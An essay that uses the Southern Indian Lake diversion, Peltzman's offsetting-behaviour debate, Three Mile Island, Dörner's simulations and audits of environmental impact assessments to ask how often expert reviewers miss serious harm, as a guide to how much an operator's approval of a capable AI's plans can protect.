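# How often expert reviewers miss the consequences of plans they approve, and what that suggests about checking an AI's plans

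## What counts as a consequence that reviewers missed?

Governments and public agencies ask experts to examine large projects, new drugs and new rules before they go ahead. Some of the plans that pass do serious harm that no reviewer foresaw. One well-documented case is Southern Indian Lake in northern Manitoba, Canada. In 1976 the electricity company Manitoba Hydro dammed the lake's natural outlet, raised the water by 3 metres and sent about three-quarters of the Churchill River south through a new channel to drive power stations on the Nelson River. The lake then supported the largest commercial fishery in northern Manitoba, mostly whitefish. Scientists who studied the scheme beforehand expected the whitefish to have some trouble spawning at first and then recover. Instead the fishery collapsed, as Lehman recounts in *Raising the Level of a Subarctic Lake*. The total catch eventually fell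 to a third of what it had been, and flooded soil released mercury that raised levels in pike and walleye above the Canadian limit for sale.

How often do expert reviewers approve a plan without seeing a serious harm it later causes, and does the answer carry over to people who check the plans of a highly capable AI? Under one proposal, called task-directed AGI or a genie, a broadly capable AI would carry out only limited tasks for an operator, who sets the task and can approve or reject the AI's plan. The operator's approval is weak protection if experienced reviewers with months to work often overlook serious harm from ordinary dams and drugs, but it may be strong protection if they seldom do.

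A review is an examination of a plan by people who can approve, change or refuse it before anyone carries it out. Forecasts from that stage are ex ante, measurements from afterwards are ex post, and an audit is a later study that compares the two. Real procedures fit the definition of a review loosely. In Manitoba, a 1970 review by a firm of consulting engineers, done without substantial fieldwork, helped persuade Manitoba Hydro to raise the lake by 3 metres instead of the 10 it had wanted. A board set up by the federal and provincial governments then studied the 3-metre plan in much more depth, but Manitoba Hydro had already settled the design and the building schedule, so the board's scientists could make forecasts but not refuse the plan. The diversion had held an interim licence since 1973, according to *Final hope for those impacted by Churchill River Diversion*, from APTN News, and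 construction was under way when the board's final report came out in April 1975.

### Unanticipated and unintended

An unanticipated consequence is an effect that the people who planned or approved an action did not foresee. The term goes back to the American sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton warned against equating unforeseen consequences with undesirable ones. At Southern Indian Lake, for example, the water became colder after the flooding, and a formerly rare crustacean, *Mysis relicta*, became common. Nobody had forecast either change, and neither is obviously harmful.

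An unintended consequence is an effect that the planners did not aim for, though they may have foreseen it. Frank de Zwart argues in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015) that social scientists gradually replaced Merton's word, "unanticipated", with "unintended" and came to treat the two as synonyms. In his view, they therefore overlooked the effects that officials foresee and do not want but allow anyway.

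Unanticipated consequences are always unintended, since nobody aims at what they have not thought of, but an unintended consequence may have been anticipated. A dam builder may expect to flood a forest, for example, without that being the purpose of the dam. So a researcher who collects the "unintended consequences" of approved projects will include many harms that the reviewers considered and accepted, and will overstate how much they missed. The confusion can also make officials look better, because they can call a harm unintended and leave the public to assume that nobody foresaw it.

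### Four kinds of outcome

When an approved plan does harm, there are four possibilities. The reviewers may have foreseen the harm and accepted it. They may have made a size error, naming the right effect but getting its size, place or timing wrong. They may have made an omission, never listing the effect. Or somebody may have warned of the harm, and the people in charge overruled the warning. The Southern Indian Lake case includes examples of all four.

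The accepted loss was a modest decline in the lake's productivity. In their 1974 summary of the board's work on fish and water, R. E. Hecky and H. A. Ayles forecast that biological production across the lake would fall by 10% on average in the long run, and the commercial catch by 13%. The board cited the 10% figure repeatedly in its 1975 summary, and the diversion still opened the next year. As early as April 1968, a senior Manitoba Hydro manager had openly told the people of South Indian Lake, the Cree community on the shore, that they would be making "a sacrifice" for the rest of Manitoba (Djordjevic, 2023, *Encountering Settler Colonialism in Hydroelectric Development at Southern Indian Lake*).

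Everyone expected the new shoreline to erode, but they greatly underestimated how much. Bare rock had made up 76% of the old shore. The raised water stood above the rock, against frozen clay and silt, which it thawed and undercut until the bank slumped and storms carried the debris away. Bodaly, Rosenberg and colleagues (1984), in *Ecological Effects of Hydroelectric Development in Northern Manitoba, Canada*, report that less than 5% of the shore's length was actively eroding before the water rose, and that the shore then retreated by up to 10 metres a year (Lehman's figure is 12). Two scientists who surveyed the damage predicted in 1984 that the shoreline would need at least 35 years to settle.

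Mercury counts as an omission because neither review listed it as a danger. The soils around the lake held no unusual amount of the metal, but bacteria in flooded soil turn even ordinary traces into a form that builds up in fish, especially those that eat other fish.

The whitefish collapse is harder to classify. Hecky and Ayles predicted that the fishery would decline, and by more than the lake's overall production. If the effect is described simply as a decline in the fishery, they made a size error, because they forecast a 13% drop and the observed drop was about two-thirds. The comparison is a little unfair, since their figure was for the lake's long-run state. But much of the damage happened in a way they had not described. Whitefish moved away from the traditional grounds, probably because the currents had changed, and the catch for a given effort there fell by about half. The fishermen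 moved to basins they had always avoided, where the fish were darker and full of parasitic cysts. In 1982 the lake lost its "export" grade and the value of the catch fell sharply. If the effect is described as "the lake loses its export grade", the reviewers missed it entirely. An auditor has to choose how specifically to describe an effect before deciding whether anyone foresaw it, and that choice can determine whether a miss counts as a size error or an omission.

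In 1966 a deputy minister and the chairman of Manitoba Hydro commissioned an impact study from the University of Manitoba. The university's team, which included geologists, engineers, anthropologists and zoologists, delivered an incomplete draft in January 1967. The draft warned against raising the lake and estimated that the community would lose at least $11 million, Djordjevic writes. Manitoba Hydro called the work subjective and not interdisciplinary. Someone recalled the copies, and the public never saw them.

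That team was writing about the 10-metre plan, so it shouldn't be credited with predicting the effects of the 3-metre plan. Sanderson, writing after twelve years of operation, cites a 1972 work in which Bocking dismissed the change to 3 metres as a meaningless gesture because the first few feet of extra water would do the most damage. The engineers of 1970 had assumed that the harm would grow in proportion to the rise. Bocking was right about this. According to Lehman, severe erosion set in as soon as the water rose above its natural range, and a higher lake would have been only slightly worse.

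The same erosion is a size error when judged against what the official reviewers expected, and an overruled warning when judged against what anyone had said. Calling a consequence "unforeseen" is therefore incomplete without saying who failed to foresee it. A strict count of misses includes only what the reviewers themselves omitted. That rule is defensible, but it leaves out the erosion, which was among the worst things to happen to the lake. An audit that reports omissions without size errors will make a review look better than it was.

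### Attribution, intention and hindsight

Merton named two difficulties in studying unforeseen effects. One is attribution, or working out how much of what happened afterwards the action caused. The other is establishing what the actors were trying to do.

Even the cause of the erosion is disputed. A monitoring programme by the province and Manitoba Hydro concluded in 2019 that wind can cause extensive erosion at the lake and that the erosion appears to be independent of water levels. Djordjevic replies that wind could do this only because the flooding had already ruined the natural shore. Measurements by Bodaly and colleagues favour that reply. Wind-driven waves did erode the shore, but they were cutting into thawing clay that the lake had not reached before the flooding, so the wind's role does not rule out the flooding as a cause.

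Other cases need a comparison that nobody can now make. O-Pipon-Na-Piwin Cree Nation (OPCN), as the community at South Indian Lake is now called, objected to a later official assessment of the region's dams because it set no pre-development baseline for measuring change. The diversion's effects are still disputed. Its 50-year licence expired on 1 September 2026 (Braun, *Time to revamp Hydro's water licence*, 2026). Six weeks later another First Nation, Tataskweyak Cree Nation, sued the federal government, alleging that the diversion had damaged the sturgeon of the lower Churchill River (Modjeski, *Manitoba First Nation taking federal government, department to court over damage*, 2026). The claim depends partly on how those sturgeon would have fared if the river had not been diverted.

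People revise their accounts of what they intended after the fact, like Merton's rider who falls off a horse and announces that he was simply dismounting. In Manitoba, it is unclear whether the break-up of the community's way of life was a side effect at all. A second group of consultants, writing in 1967, believed that remote Indigenous settlements had no future and that the flooding would merely "move forward the breakup of this community". Readers could call that a foreseen cost or a result the consultants half welcomed, but the consultants expected it either way. The cabinet and Manitoba Hydro may not have thought the same way. The engineers' purpose was cheap power, and a plan that involves so many people does not have a single intention behind it.

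Missing documents make this worse, because an auditor who had only the published record wouldn't know that the university's team had objected. The auditor might then classify the loss as unforeseen, even though the utility had been told about it in writing.

Hindsight, on the other hand, can make a consequence look easier to foresee than it was. Hecky and several colleagues reviewed their own forecasts in 1984, and by Lehman's account they seemed to blame themselves for missing the mercury and the fall in fish quality, because they had already had some of the relevant information. That looks harsh on mercury, since the earliest study of mercury in reservoirs that Lehman cites dates from 1975, the year after Hecky and Ayles wrote up their forecasts. The blame is fairer for the whitefish. They had expected catches on the old grounds to thin out, they had worried that the diversion might disorient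 migrating fish, and fishermen were already avoiding the basins with inferior stock, but nobody connected these three points.

Merton pointed out that it is circular to say reviewers would have foreseen every consequence with enough knowledge, because "enough" can only mean enough to foresee the effect. The same could be said of any mistake, so it doesn't explain why one happened. He also thought ignorance was only one of several causes. Hecky and his colleagues offered a better explanation, because it could turn out to be false. They said that assessors overlook responses that are not part of their existing models, and that the models in this case came from reservoirs without thawing clay shores. To judge a reviewer fairly, we should start from what was available at the time and ask whether someone who did not know the outcome would have picked out the right worry from all the others.

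### Two different rates

If an auditor can identify which approved plans did serious harm that the reviewers did not foresee, the auditor can calculate two rates. The failure rate among approved plans is the number of these plans divided by the number of approved plans. The miss rate is the same number divided by the number of submitted plans that would cause serious harm if carried out, including those the reviewers refused.

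The two are easy to confuse because the top of the fraction is the same. If *h* is the share of submitted plans that would do serious harm, and *a* is the share that reviewers approve, then

failure rate = miss rate × *h* / *a*

A low failure rate can therefore mean that the reviewers are good at catching dangerous plans, or just that few people submit such plans. We need the miss rate to tell how good the reviewers are.

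Researchers can seldom calculate how often reviewers are wrong to refuse a plan, because nobody carries out a refused plan. Manitoba Hydro never raised Southern Indian Lake by 10 metres, and Lehman's statement that this would have been only slightly worse is an inference from how the shore behaved after a rise of 3 metres. Most refusals lack even that much evidence. The reviewers may have stopped a disaster or raised a false alarm, a warning of serious harm that turns out to be wrong, and the record looks the same either way. Reviewers can also lower the miss rate by refusing nearly everything, and an audit of approved plans won't show what was lost through those refusals.

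Many approved plans go ahead without anyone checking the results, which leaves a gap in any estimate of the failure rate. Southern Indian Lake is an exception. Federal scientists began collecting data before the flooding, followed the lake for about a decade and published 17 papers on it in 1984. Hecky and his colleagues thought little of the forecasts in the two reviews, but they valued the fieldwork because it had recorded the lake before it changed, and any later study might have been meaningless without that record. Even at this lake, Djordjevic notes, nobody has monitored the erosion since 1992. Counting every unmonitored plan as a success makes the failure rate too low, but relying on cases that somebody thought worth a long investigation, such as Southern Indian Lake, may well make it too high.

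## Why do plans have effects that nobody foresaw?

Merton's 1936 essay gives five causes of unanticipated consequences: ignorance, error, the pull of immediate interests, the pull of basic values, and predictions that change what they predict. Mica (2015) reports in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* that later sociologists extended the list, absorbed it or dropped it, often without knowing of one another's changes. The list is still a good place to start, because a more expert reviewer could remove some of these causes but do little about others.

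### Merton's five causes

Merton's category of ignorance included chance effects, where so many small influences bear on an outcome that nobody can calculate it, as well as facts a diligent person could have looked up. He also pointed out that finding out more takes time and effort that people need for other things. Experts can therefore remedy ignorance only when somebody already has the missing knowledge, or can get it in time without too much effort or expense. The American swine flu programme of 1976 ran into both problems. Federal health officials feared an epidemic that winter, and the programme vaccinated about 45 million people. The epidemic never came, and in December the government halted the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts the extra risk at about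 one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 volunteers would on average have produced a tenth of a case, and a trial big enough to reveal the risk would probably have finished too late to protect people that winter.

People can make mistakes when they assess the present situation, predict how it will change, choose what to do or carry out their choice. In 1970, engineers wrongly predicted that the damage to Southern Indian Lake would grow in proportion to the rise in the water, and someone who knew more about frozen clay might have corrected them. But Merton also counted habit as a source of error. People assume that what worked before will work again, and experts have more past experience on which to base that assumption.

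Prior knowledge can get in the way of learning how a system works. *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* (Buchner, 1995) describes an experiment by the psychologist Beckmann in which participants had to learn to control a small system of equations. Some were shown the equations as an abstract machine with three dials and three gauges, and others as a cherry tree, with water, light and warmth as the inputs and the numbers of cherries, leaves and insects as the outputs. The participants with the machine learned how it worked, but those with the tree learned nothing, presumably because they kept to what they already believed about trees. A specialist who has spent twenty years on rocky reservoirs could have the same trouble with a clay one.

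Merton's pull of immediate interests occurs when people want the first result of an action so much that they give no thought to the later ones. American quotas on imported steel are a plausible case. The journalist Rob Norton explains in Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* that the quotas protect steel companies and their workers, but also make American carmakers pay more for steel than their foreign competitors do. Any trade economist could point this out, but a government that has promised to save the steel mills may not want to hear it, just as Manitoba Hydro did not want to hear from the university's team in 1967. The remedy is a reviewer who has no stake in the first result and has the power to refuse the plan, rather than one who knows more.

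Norton thinks Merton is describing wilful ignorance, where people choose to disregard side effects. If so, people foresaw some of the effects they didn't intend.

Basic values can also narrow attention, because someone who feels that an act is right in itself may regard its consequences as irrelevant. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and self-denial produced wealth that then undermined the self-denial. Norton gives a policy example, though he classes it under interests: a country might ban abortion on moral grounds without considering that some of the children born as a result might be unwanted and more dependent on the state. Expertise does little here, because a demographer can forecast these effects but cannot make a legislature treat them as relevant.

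Merton's last cause is that a public prediction can change the thing it predicts. Norton writes that twentieth-century warnings of mass starvation from population growth helped spur the farming advances that have since made it unlikely. An auditor would count those warnings as false alarms, even though they may have helped prevent the starvation they predicted. An environmental review could be scored the same way if it warned of mercury in a lake and local people stopped eating the pike.

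More expertise may make this problem worse, because people react more strongly to a forecast they trust. But in 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction. Let *R*(*p*) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes the prediction *p*. A correct public prediction is a number *p* for which *R*(*p*) = *p*. At least one such number exists if the outcome lies within fixed limits, such as 0% and 100%, and small changes in the prediction never cause sudden jumps in the outcome. Finding it requires knowing how people will react, which the forecaster usually doesn't know.

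### People adapt to the rule

Merton's list is mostly about how planners think, while much of the later work is about how other people keep pursuing their own ends under whatever rule the planners make. In 1968 Vermont banned roadside billboards and large signs to protect its scenery. Norton reports that businesses put up enormous "sculptures" instead, including a 16-ton gorilla holding a real Volkswagen Beetle outside a car dealership.

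The best-known argument of this kind is about car safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety standards that the US government had imposed on new cars in the 1960s. He argued that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash drive more "intensely", and that extra deaths among people outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

Some arithmetic shows how strong that claim is. Suppose a device cuts the chance of dying in a given crash by a share *s*, and drivers respond in a way that raises the number of crashes by a share *c*. Deaths inside the car are then (1 − *s*)(1 + *c*) times what they were. The benefit disappears only if *c* reaches *s*/(1 − *s*), so a device that makes crashes 20% less deadly would need 25% more crashes to cancel it. But the device doesn't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so a modest increase in crashes could put them at greater risk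 even while drivers become safer.

Economists and safety researchers have tested Peltzman's claim for fifty years. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) countered it with several studies in which seat belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) did find some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) estimated Peltzman's own model again with richer data, and the effect almost disappeared. However, Sen found in 2001 that Canada's seat-belt laws had saved fewer lives than forecast because people drove more aggressively. *On the Road Again*, a paper on car insurance, cites that result as support for Peltzman.

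According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most of the tests found at least some offsetting, but those tests used national or state totals, which mix drivers who have a device with drivers who don't. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, the three looked at individual drivers instead. They found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and took this to mean that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

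Motor racing provides cleaner data, though its drivers are less typical. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless. A 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, cited in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint in the American NASCAR series led to more accidents per race but almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. Racing drivers gain much more from a little extra speed than commuters do, so the Formula One result is probably close to the upper limit of how much riskier driving can offset safety measures.

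Peltzman has since called his paper "a primitive piece of work", but he says in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that his critics accept the idea of an offsetting response and dispute only its size. That seems a fair account of most of the evidence. A reviewer in the 1960s had little excuse for ignoring adaptation. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), Leonard Evans quotes a late-1930s argument that drivers with better brakes soon allow themselves the same relative margin as before, and anyone who knew that literature could have listed riskier driving among the effects. Estimating its size was much harder, and half a century of data has not fully settled it. The Vermont gorilla was harder still to foresee, because a reviewer might have guessed that shopkeepers would look for a substitute without having any idea what it would be.

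### Parts of a system interact

Some effects of a plan come from the way its parts interact. In *System Effects* (1997), the political scientist Robert Jervis defined a system by two properties: a change in some parts produces changes in others, and the whole behaves in ways that the parts do not. So nobody can work out the result of two actions in a system by studying each separately and adding up the answers. The whitefish collapse at Southern Indian Lake fits this description, since the forecasters knew something about each cause but did not connect them.

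Such effects are hard for a reviewer to catch because the parts of a plan can combine in so many ways. A plan with 20 parts has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most of these combinations don't matter, and expertise is largely knowing which ones to skip. That knowledge comes from earlier cases, so experts should do fairly well on familiar combinations and poorly on new ones. Dividing the review among specialists makes the parts easier to check, but it can make the combinations harder to check unless someone is responsible for those that span specialties.

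Charles Perrow, a sociologist, made a stronger claim about hazardous technology in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident that no one anticipated, however competent its staff. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the staff cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so fast that nobody has time to step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system's design, not because they are common.

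His main case was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that the federal regulator had licensed the year before. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor, and the engineers had considered most of them separately.

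Perrow added that safety devices can themselves cause accidents, since each adds a part that can interact with the others. Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley, replied that air traffic control and aircraft carriers have both of the features Perrow described and still go for long periods without disaster. They credit constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it doesn't predict when an accident will happen, so a long safe record can always be attributed to luck. Still, the carriers' safety depends mostly on what crews do during operation, and a review that ends when a plan is approved doesn't benefit from that.

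### Dietrich Dörner's simulated governments

Researchers can't run a real region repeatedly to see how often its rulers ruin it, so from the 1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner simulated places on a computer and put people in charge of them. In a lecture, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and Acting under Uncertainty and Complexity"), Dörner (1983) remarked that most people who write to newspapers about politics believe they could do better if someone let them, and his group's experiments gave volunteers that chance. Participants asked questions, gave whatever orders they liked and saw the results. The researchers recorded the sessions and counted what people did.

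One of the places was Tanaland, a fictional region of Africa. Its ruler had six planning sessions over ten simulated years in which to irrigate fields, build dams and roads, improve medical care, or cancel earlier decisions, according to Leadership Reverie's *Sim City* (2022). The first three sessions generally went well, but famine followed, typically around month 88 according to *The Logic of Failure* (2011), a Terse Systems blog post named after Dörner's book. More food and better medicine had made the population grow exponentially, while the food supply grew only linearly.

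An example with invented numbers helps explain why this surprised people. Suppose 100 people have food for 150, the population grows by 7% a year, and each year's improvements provide food for another 5 people. After five years there are 140 people and food for 175. After ten years there are 197 people and food for 200, and a year later people go hungry. A ruler who checked only whether there was enough food would have seen no problem for ten years, because the warning sign was the shrinking surplus.

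In the larger study, 48 people each acted as mayor of a simulated small town called Lohhausen, or Greenvale in the English version of the book. They were students with no special preparation (Dörner and Funke (2017), *Complex Problem Solving*). The town owned its main employer, a watch factory, and the mayors could change taxes, housing, working conditions and much else. Buchner reports that the simulation had more than 2,000 closely connected variables and that each mayor governed for ten simulated years over eight two-hour sessions. Their only instruction, which was vague on purpose, was to make sure that the town prospered. Many of the 48 ruined it, with mass unemployment and failing businesses (*Dietrich Dorner* (2008), on the blog Why Iraq Happened), while others ran it well.

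The unsuccessful participants tended to take up whichever problem was most conspicuous and drop it when a worse one appeared. Some jumped between topics, and others got absorbed in details. They reasoned in single chains of cause and effect, so they overlooked side effects. When things went wrong, some blamed other people or looked for a way out. One responded to a fall in factory output by threatening to execute workers for sabotage. Another, told of a famine, said that people would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren.

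The successful participants worked out what "prosper" should mean and kept fairly steady priorities from session to session. They stayed with a topic longer and sometimes stopped to examine their own methods. As the game went on, they asked fewer but more detailed questions and repeated the answers to themselves. They also made more decisions and backed each main measure with several supporting ones. For example, a mayor who tackled the housing shortage would pair building with ways to pay for it. Dörner compared the very best participants with the very worst, which makes the pattern clear but exaggerates how well it would separate everyone in between.

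Dörner told his audience that neither intelligence nor subject of study explained who did well. Later work has made that less certain. In some experiments Buchner reviews, intelligence did predict performance, depending on how much of the system's workings participants could see and which component of intelligence the researchers measured. Dörner's team also tested whether training helped. They taught one group of Greenvale mayors about feedback and critical variables, taught another a formal decision procedure, and gave a control group a vague course in "creative thinking". In a passage of the book that the blog Isegoria quotes, Dörner says that the first two groups found their training moderately helpful and talked about the problems better afterwards, but that all three groups performed alike.

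Experience with the subject looks more promising. A 1981 study by Reither compared development workers who had spent six to eight years in poor countries with postgraduates about to start the same career. When they governed a simulated region of West Africa, the novices were more likely to ignore side effects. In 1987, Putz-Osterloh tested seven economics lecturers against 30 students, and the lecturers did better at running a simulated tailoring company than at helping a simulated nomadic tribe. But in a follow-up, the experts were 24 business students, and they outperformed the comparison group on both tasks. Buchner calls the findings on expertise inconsistent, which is unsurprising with groups this small.

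These games are good evidence that intelligent people overlook delayed effects and side effects in this way, but they cannot show how often professional reviewers do. Unlike reviewers, the mayors had to invent policies as well as judge them, in a town they had never seen and mostly without colleagues to argue with. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Logic of Failure* (2016) also objects that the experimenters had a lot of room to decide which policies would succeed, and that they analysed the behaviour only after seeing the results. Buchner similarly objects that nobody can work out the best possible play in a simulation as large as Lohhausen, so it is hard to say how badly a mayor did. The games do avoid one weakness of disaster inquiries, which start from a bad outcome and look backwards for a mistake. In *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, Dörner and Güss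 (2022) watched people make decisions before anyone knew how they would turn out. They describe 24 kinds of error but do not estimate how common each one is.

### Are perverse effects exaggerated?

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman argued against concluding from stories of failed plans that plans usually go wrong. He traced what he called the perversity thesis, the claim that a reform will bring about the opposite of what it aims at, through two centuries of opposition to the French Revolution, the widening of the vote and the welfare state. He also described the futility thesis, that a reform will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis, that it will endanger some earlier achievement. Opponents often claim both perversity and futility, although a reform that changes nothing cannot make matters worse.

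Hirschman agreed that some reforms backfire, but he thought people claimed this far more often than it happened, partly because the argument is so satisfying to make. A harmful side effect usually cancels only part of a reform's benefit, and some side effects are welcome, as when compulsory schooling made it easier for mothers to take paid work. Governments also make policy in small repeated steps, so they have a chance to notice when a policy backfires and correct it.

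Norton's article is an example of what he was complaining about. Norton writes that the law of unintended consequences "is at work always and everywhere", and supports this with cases in which something went wrong. In one case, the harm was only a forecast. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, many coastal states made tanker operators liable without limit. Shell began to hire independent ships instead of using its own fleet, and Norton concluded that spills would become more likely, because reputable owners would leave the business to careless ones. Large spills worldwide then fell from about eight a year in the 1990s to about three a year in the 2000s, according to ITOPF, a spill-response organisation funded by tanker owners. Other rules changed over the same period, notably the move to double hulls, so the fall doesn't prove that the liability laws were harmless, but it does show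 why a plausible story about incentives needs checking.

Defenders can fairly reply that such arguments can be checked. Peltzman proposed a mechanism and predicted a measurable result, which other researchers then measured. Most found adaptation, but several found much less than he had claimed. A critic who says that a rule will backfire should likewise be able to say who will change their behaviour, and how large the change must be to wipe out the benefit. Hirschman's point is a good reason to demand these details, but it doesn't tell us in advance which claims will fail.

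Hirschman's objection is also narrower than the question about reviewers, because it concerns only perverse effects, which leave a reform further from its own goal. A plan can reach its goal, be worth having on balance and still do serious harm that its reviewers missed. The Churchill River diversion, for example, did deliver water to the power stations. Hirschman's faith in correction is also harder to apply to projects of that kind, because nobody can restore an eroded shoreline the way a legislature can amend a liability law the following year.

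## How accurate are environmental impact assessments?

Hirschman was right that stories of failed plans can't show how often plans fail. To find that out, someone has to take a set of approved projects and check how each one turned out. Researchers have been doing this with environmental impact assessments since at least the 1980s.

An environmental impact assessment is a study of what a proposed project, such as a mine, a road or a wind farm, would do to its surroundings. The United States introduced these assessments in 1970 through the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and governments around the world later adopted them. A team of specialists lists the likely effects, proposes ways to reduce them (called mitigation), and judges how serious the remaining effects would be. Their report is called an environmental impact statement. Under NEPA, the federal agency that builds, funds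 or approves the project is responsible for the statement. Most other governments make the developer pay for the study, and the developer usually hires private consultants. A public authority then reads the report and approves the project, approves it with conditions or refuses it.

An audit therefore tests the assessors' forecasts and only indirectly tests the judgment of the officials who rely on them, because an official may have doubted a forecast and approved the project anyway. The assessors may not be neutral. A scientist writing in the online environmental magazine Ensia (2018) argues that developers may blacklist consultants who are too strict, which gives the others a reason to be lenient.

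### Audits of whole assessments

In 1987, American auditors reported on 239 forecasts from a representative cross-section of 29 impact statements. They judged few of the forecasts inaccurate and found even fewer unanticipated effects. But they could say without qualification that the impact was close to the forecast in only 30% of cases, and almost as many forecasts counted as accurate mainly because they were so vague.

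A vague forecast is hard to prove wrong. Hecky and Ayles predicted that the catch at Southern Indian Lake would fall by 13%, which is specific enough for an auditor to mark wrong. If they had written that the diversion "may have some effect on the fishery", an auditor would have had to mark the prediction right, even though the fishermen would have learned nothing from it.

In Australia, Ralf Buckley avoided this problem by looking only at testable numerical predictions. Their average accuracy was 44%, and it was lower where the impact was worse than predicted. Those errors matter most to a reviewer trying to prevent harm.

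The British results look much better. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to try to check 865 predictions from 28 projects that had received planning permission. They rated 383 predictions "accurate" or "nearly accurate" and 105 inaccurate, so 78% of the predictions they could check passed. They couldn't check the other 377, mostly because nobody had collected the data or because of the prediction's vagueness or timing. The pass rate for all 865 would be 88% if all of those were right and 44% if all were wrong.

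The 30%, 44% and 79% figures mostly measure different things, so they are not necessarily conflicting estimates of how good assessors are. The American 30% is the share of audited impacts that came close to the forecast, with no allowance for vagueness. Buckley's 44% is the average closeness of numerical forecasts, not the share that passed. The British 79% is the pass rate among checkable forecasts, counting near misses as passes. None of these figures shows how often assessors overlook serious harm, because a wrong forecast about traffic noise counts as much as a wrong forecast about drinking water.

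Effects that the assessors never listed are more relevant here, and the auditors found very few. Wood and colleagues found six across all 28 projects. Even if each of the six had occurred in a different project and done serious harm, the failure rate among approved plans would have been 21%, and the real rate for the effects they found was probably much lower. Practitioners have a similar impression. According to EIANZ, their professional body in Australia and New Zealand, assessors rarely miss an impact entirely but often predict too much or too little.

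This is not very reassuring. The British statements contained about 31 predictions per project, and when a long list uses broad headings, few effects would count as omitted. An assessor who writes "effects on fish" has arguably covered every possible effect on fish. Auditors who work from the assessors' list are also more likely to notice a wrong entry than a missing one. A site visit and a few interviews would probably reveal an unexpected smell or traffic jam, but they would reveal mercury in pike only if someone had tested the fish.

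Much of the later work follows a single project. Auditors of Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in England, compared its early building years with the forecasts and found that performance against them varied by type of local impact. Margarido, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Biodiversity Monitoring in Impact Assessment Follow-up*, reviewed 17 years of monitoring documents from a bauxite mine in the Brazilian Amazon. They assessed the quality of the monitoring rather than the accuracy of forecasts, and they note that few studies of any kind track a project's follow-up for so long.

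### What happens when somebody measures one effect

Researchers who measure one important effect have reported much worse results. In *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006) identified 183 large American mines that produced metals such as gold, silver and copper and had operated since 1975. They obtained assessments for 71 of them and chose 25 for which they could also get good water quality records. At 19 of the 25, mining had raised pollution in streams or groundwater above legal standards, usually with toxic metals, arsenic, sulphate or cyanide.

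Most of the assessors had seen the danger. Streams or other surface water broke the standards at 15 of the mines, and the assessors had rated the danger as low at only 4 of these before they took mitigation into account. Once they had allowed for the planned liners, drains and treatment works, they rated it as low at 11. Their main mistake was to trust the mitigation, which Maest and Kuipers report failed at 16 of the 25 mines in a conference summary of the same work. Other forecasts went wrong because the assessors had tested too few rock samples, underestimated the size of storms or overestimated how much a river would dilute the pollution.

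Of the 25 approved mines, 11 polluted surface water beyond the standards after the assessors had forecast a low impact. This figure is more informative than 11 out of 15, which would be unfair to treat as a miss rate of 73%. Kuipers and colleagues explain that a regulator could not normally approve a mine if the assessors expected it to break the standards, so nearly every statement forecast acceptable water. Nearly every mine that later polluted a stream was therefore bound to have such a forecast, and the assessors deserve little credit for being right about all seven mines where the surface water stayed within the limits.

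The data also suggest that a cruder method would have worked better. Thirteen of the mines lay close to surface water and had rock with a moderate or high potential to release acid or other contaminants. Eleven of these 13 broke the surface water standards, compared with 4 of the other 12. Distance to water and rock chemistry alone would therefore have sorted the mines fairly well, while the official forecasts hardly sorted them at all. Part of the cruder method's apparent success comes from hindsight, because Kuipers and colleagues used the highest rating given to each mine's rock in any of its statements, and assessors had written some of those statements after the pollution appeared.

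The study has weaknesses too. Earthworks, which campaigns against damage from mining, made the publication possible. Kuipers and colleagues also chose mines partly by how easily they could get data, and regulators may keep better records on mines that already have problems. Still, the 25 mines resembled the larger group of 71 in climate, mining method and distance from water, and selection alone seems unlikely to explain a figure as high as 19 out of 25.

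The assessments for these mines all listed water pollution as a risk, so an audit that counted only omissions would find no fault with most of them. This explains much of why assessments look so good in the broad audits and so bad here. For people who live downstream, it makes little difference whether the assessors overlooked the pollution or wrongly believed that a plastic liner would contain it.

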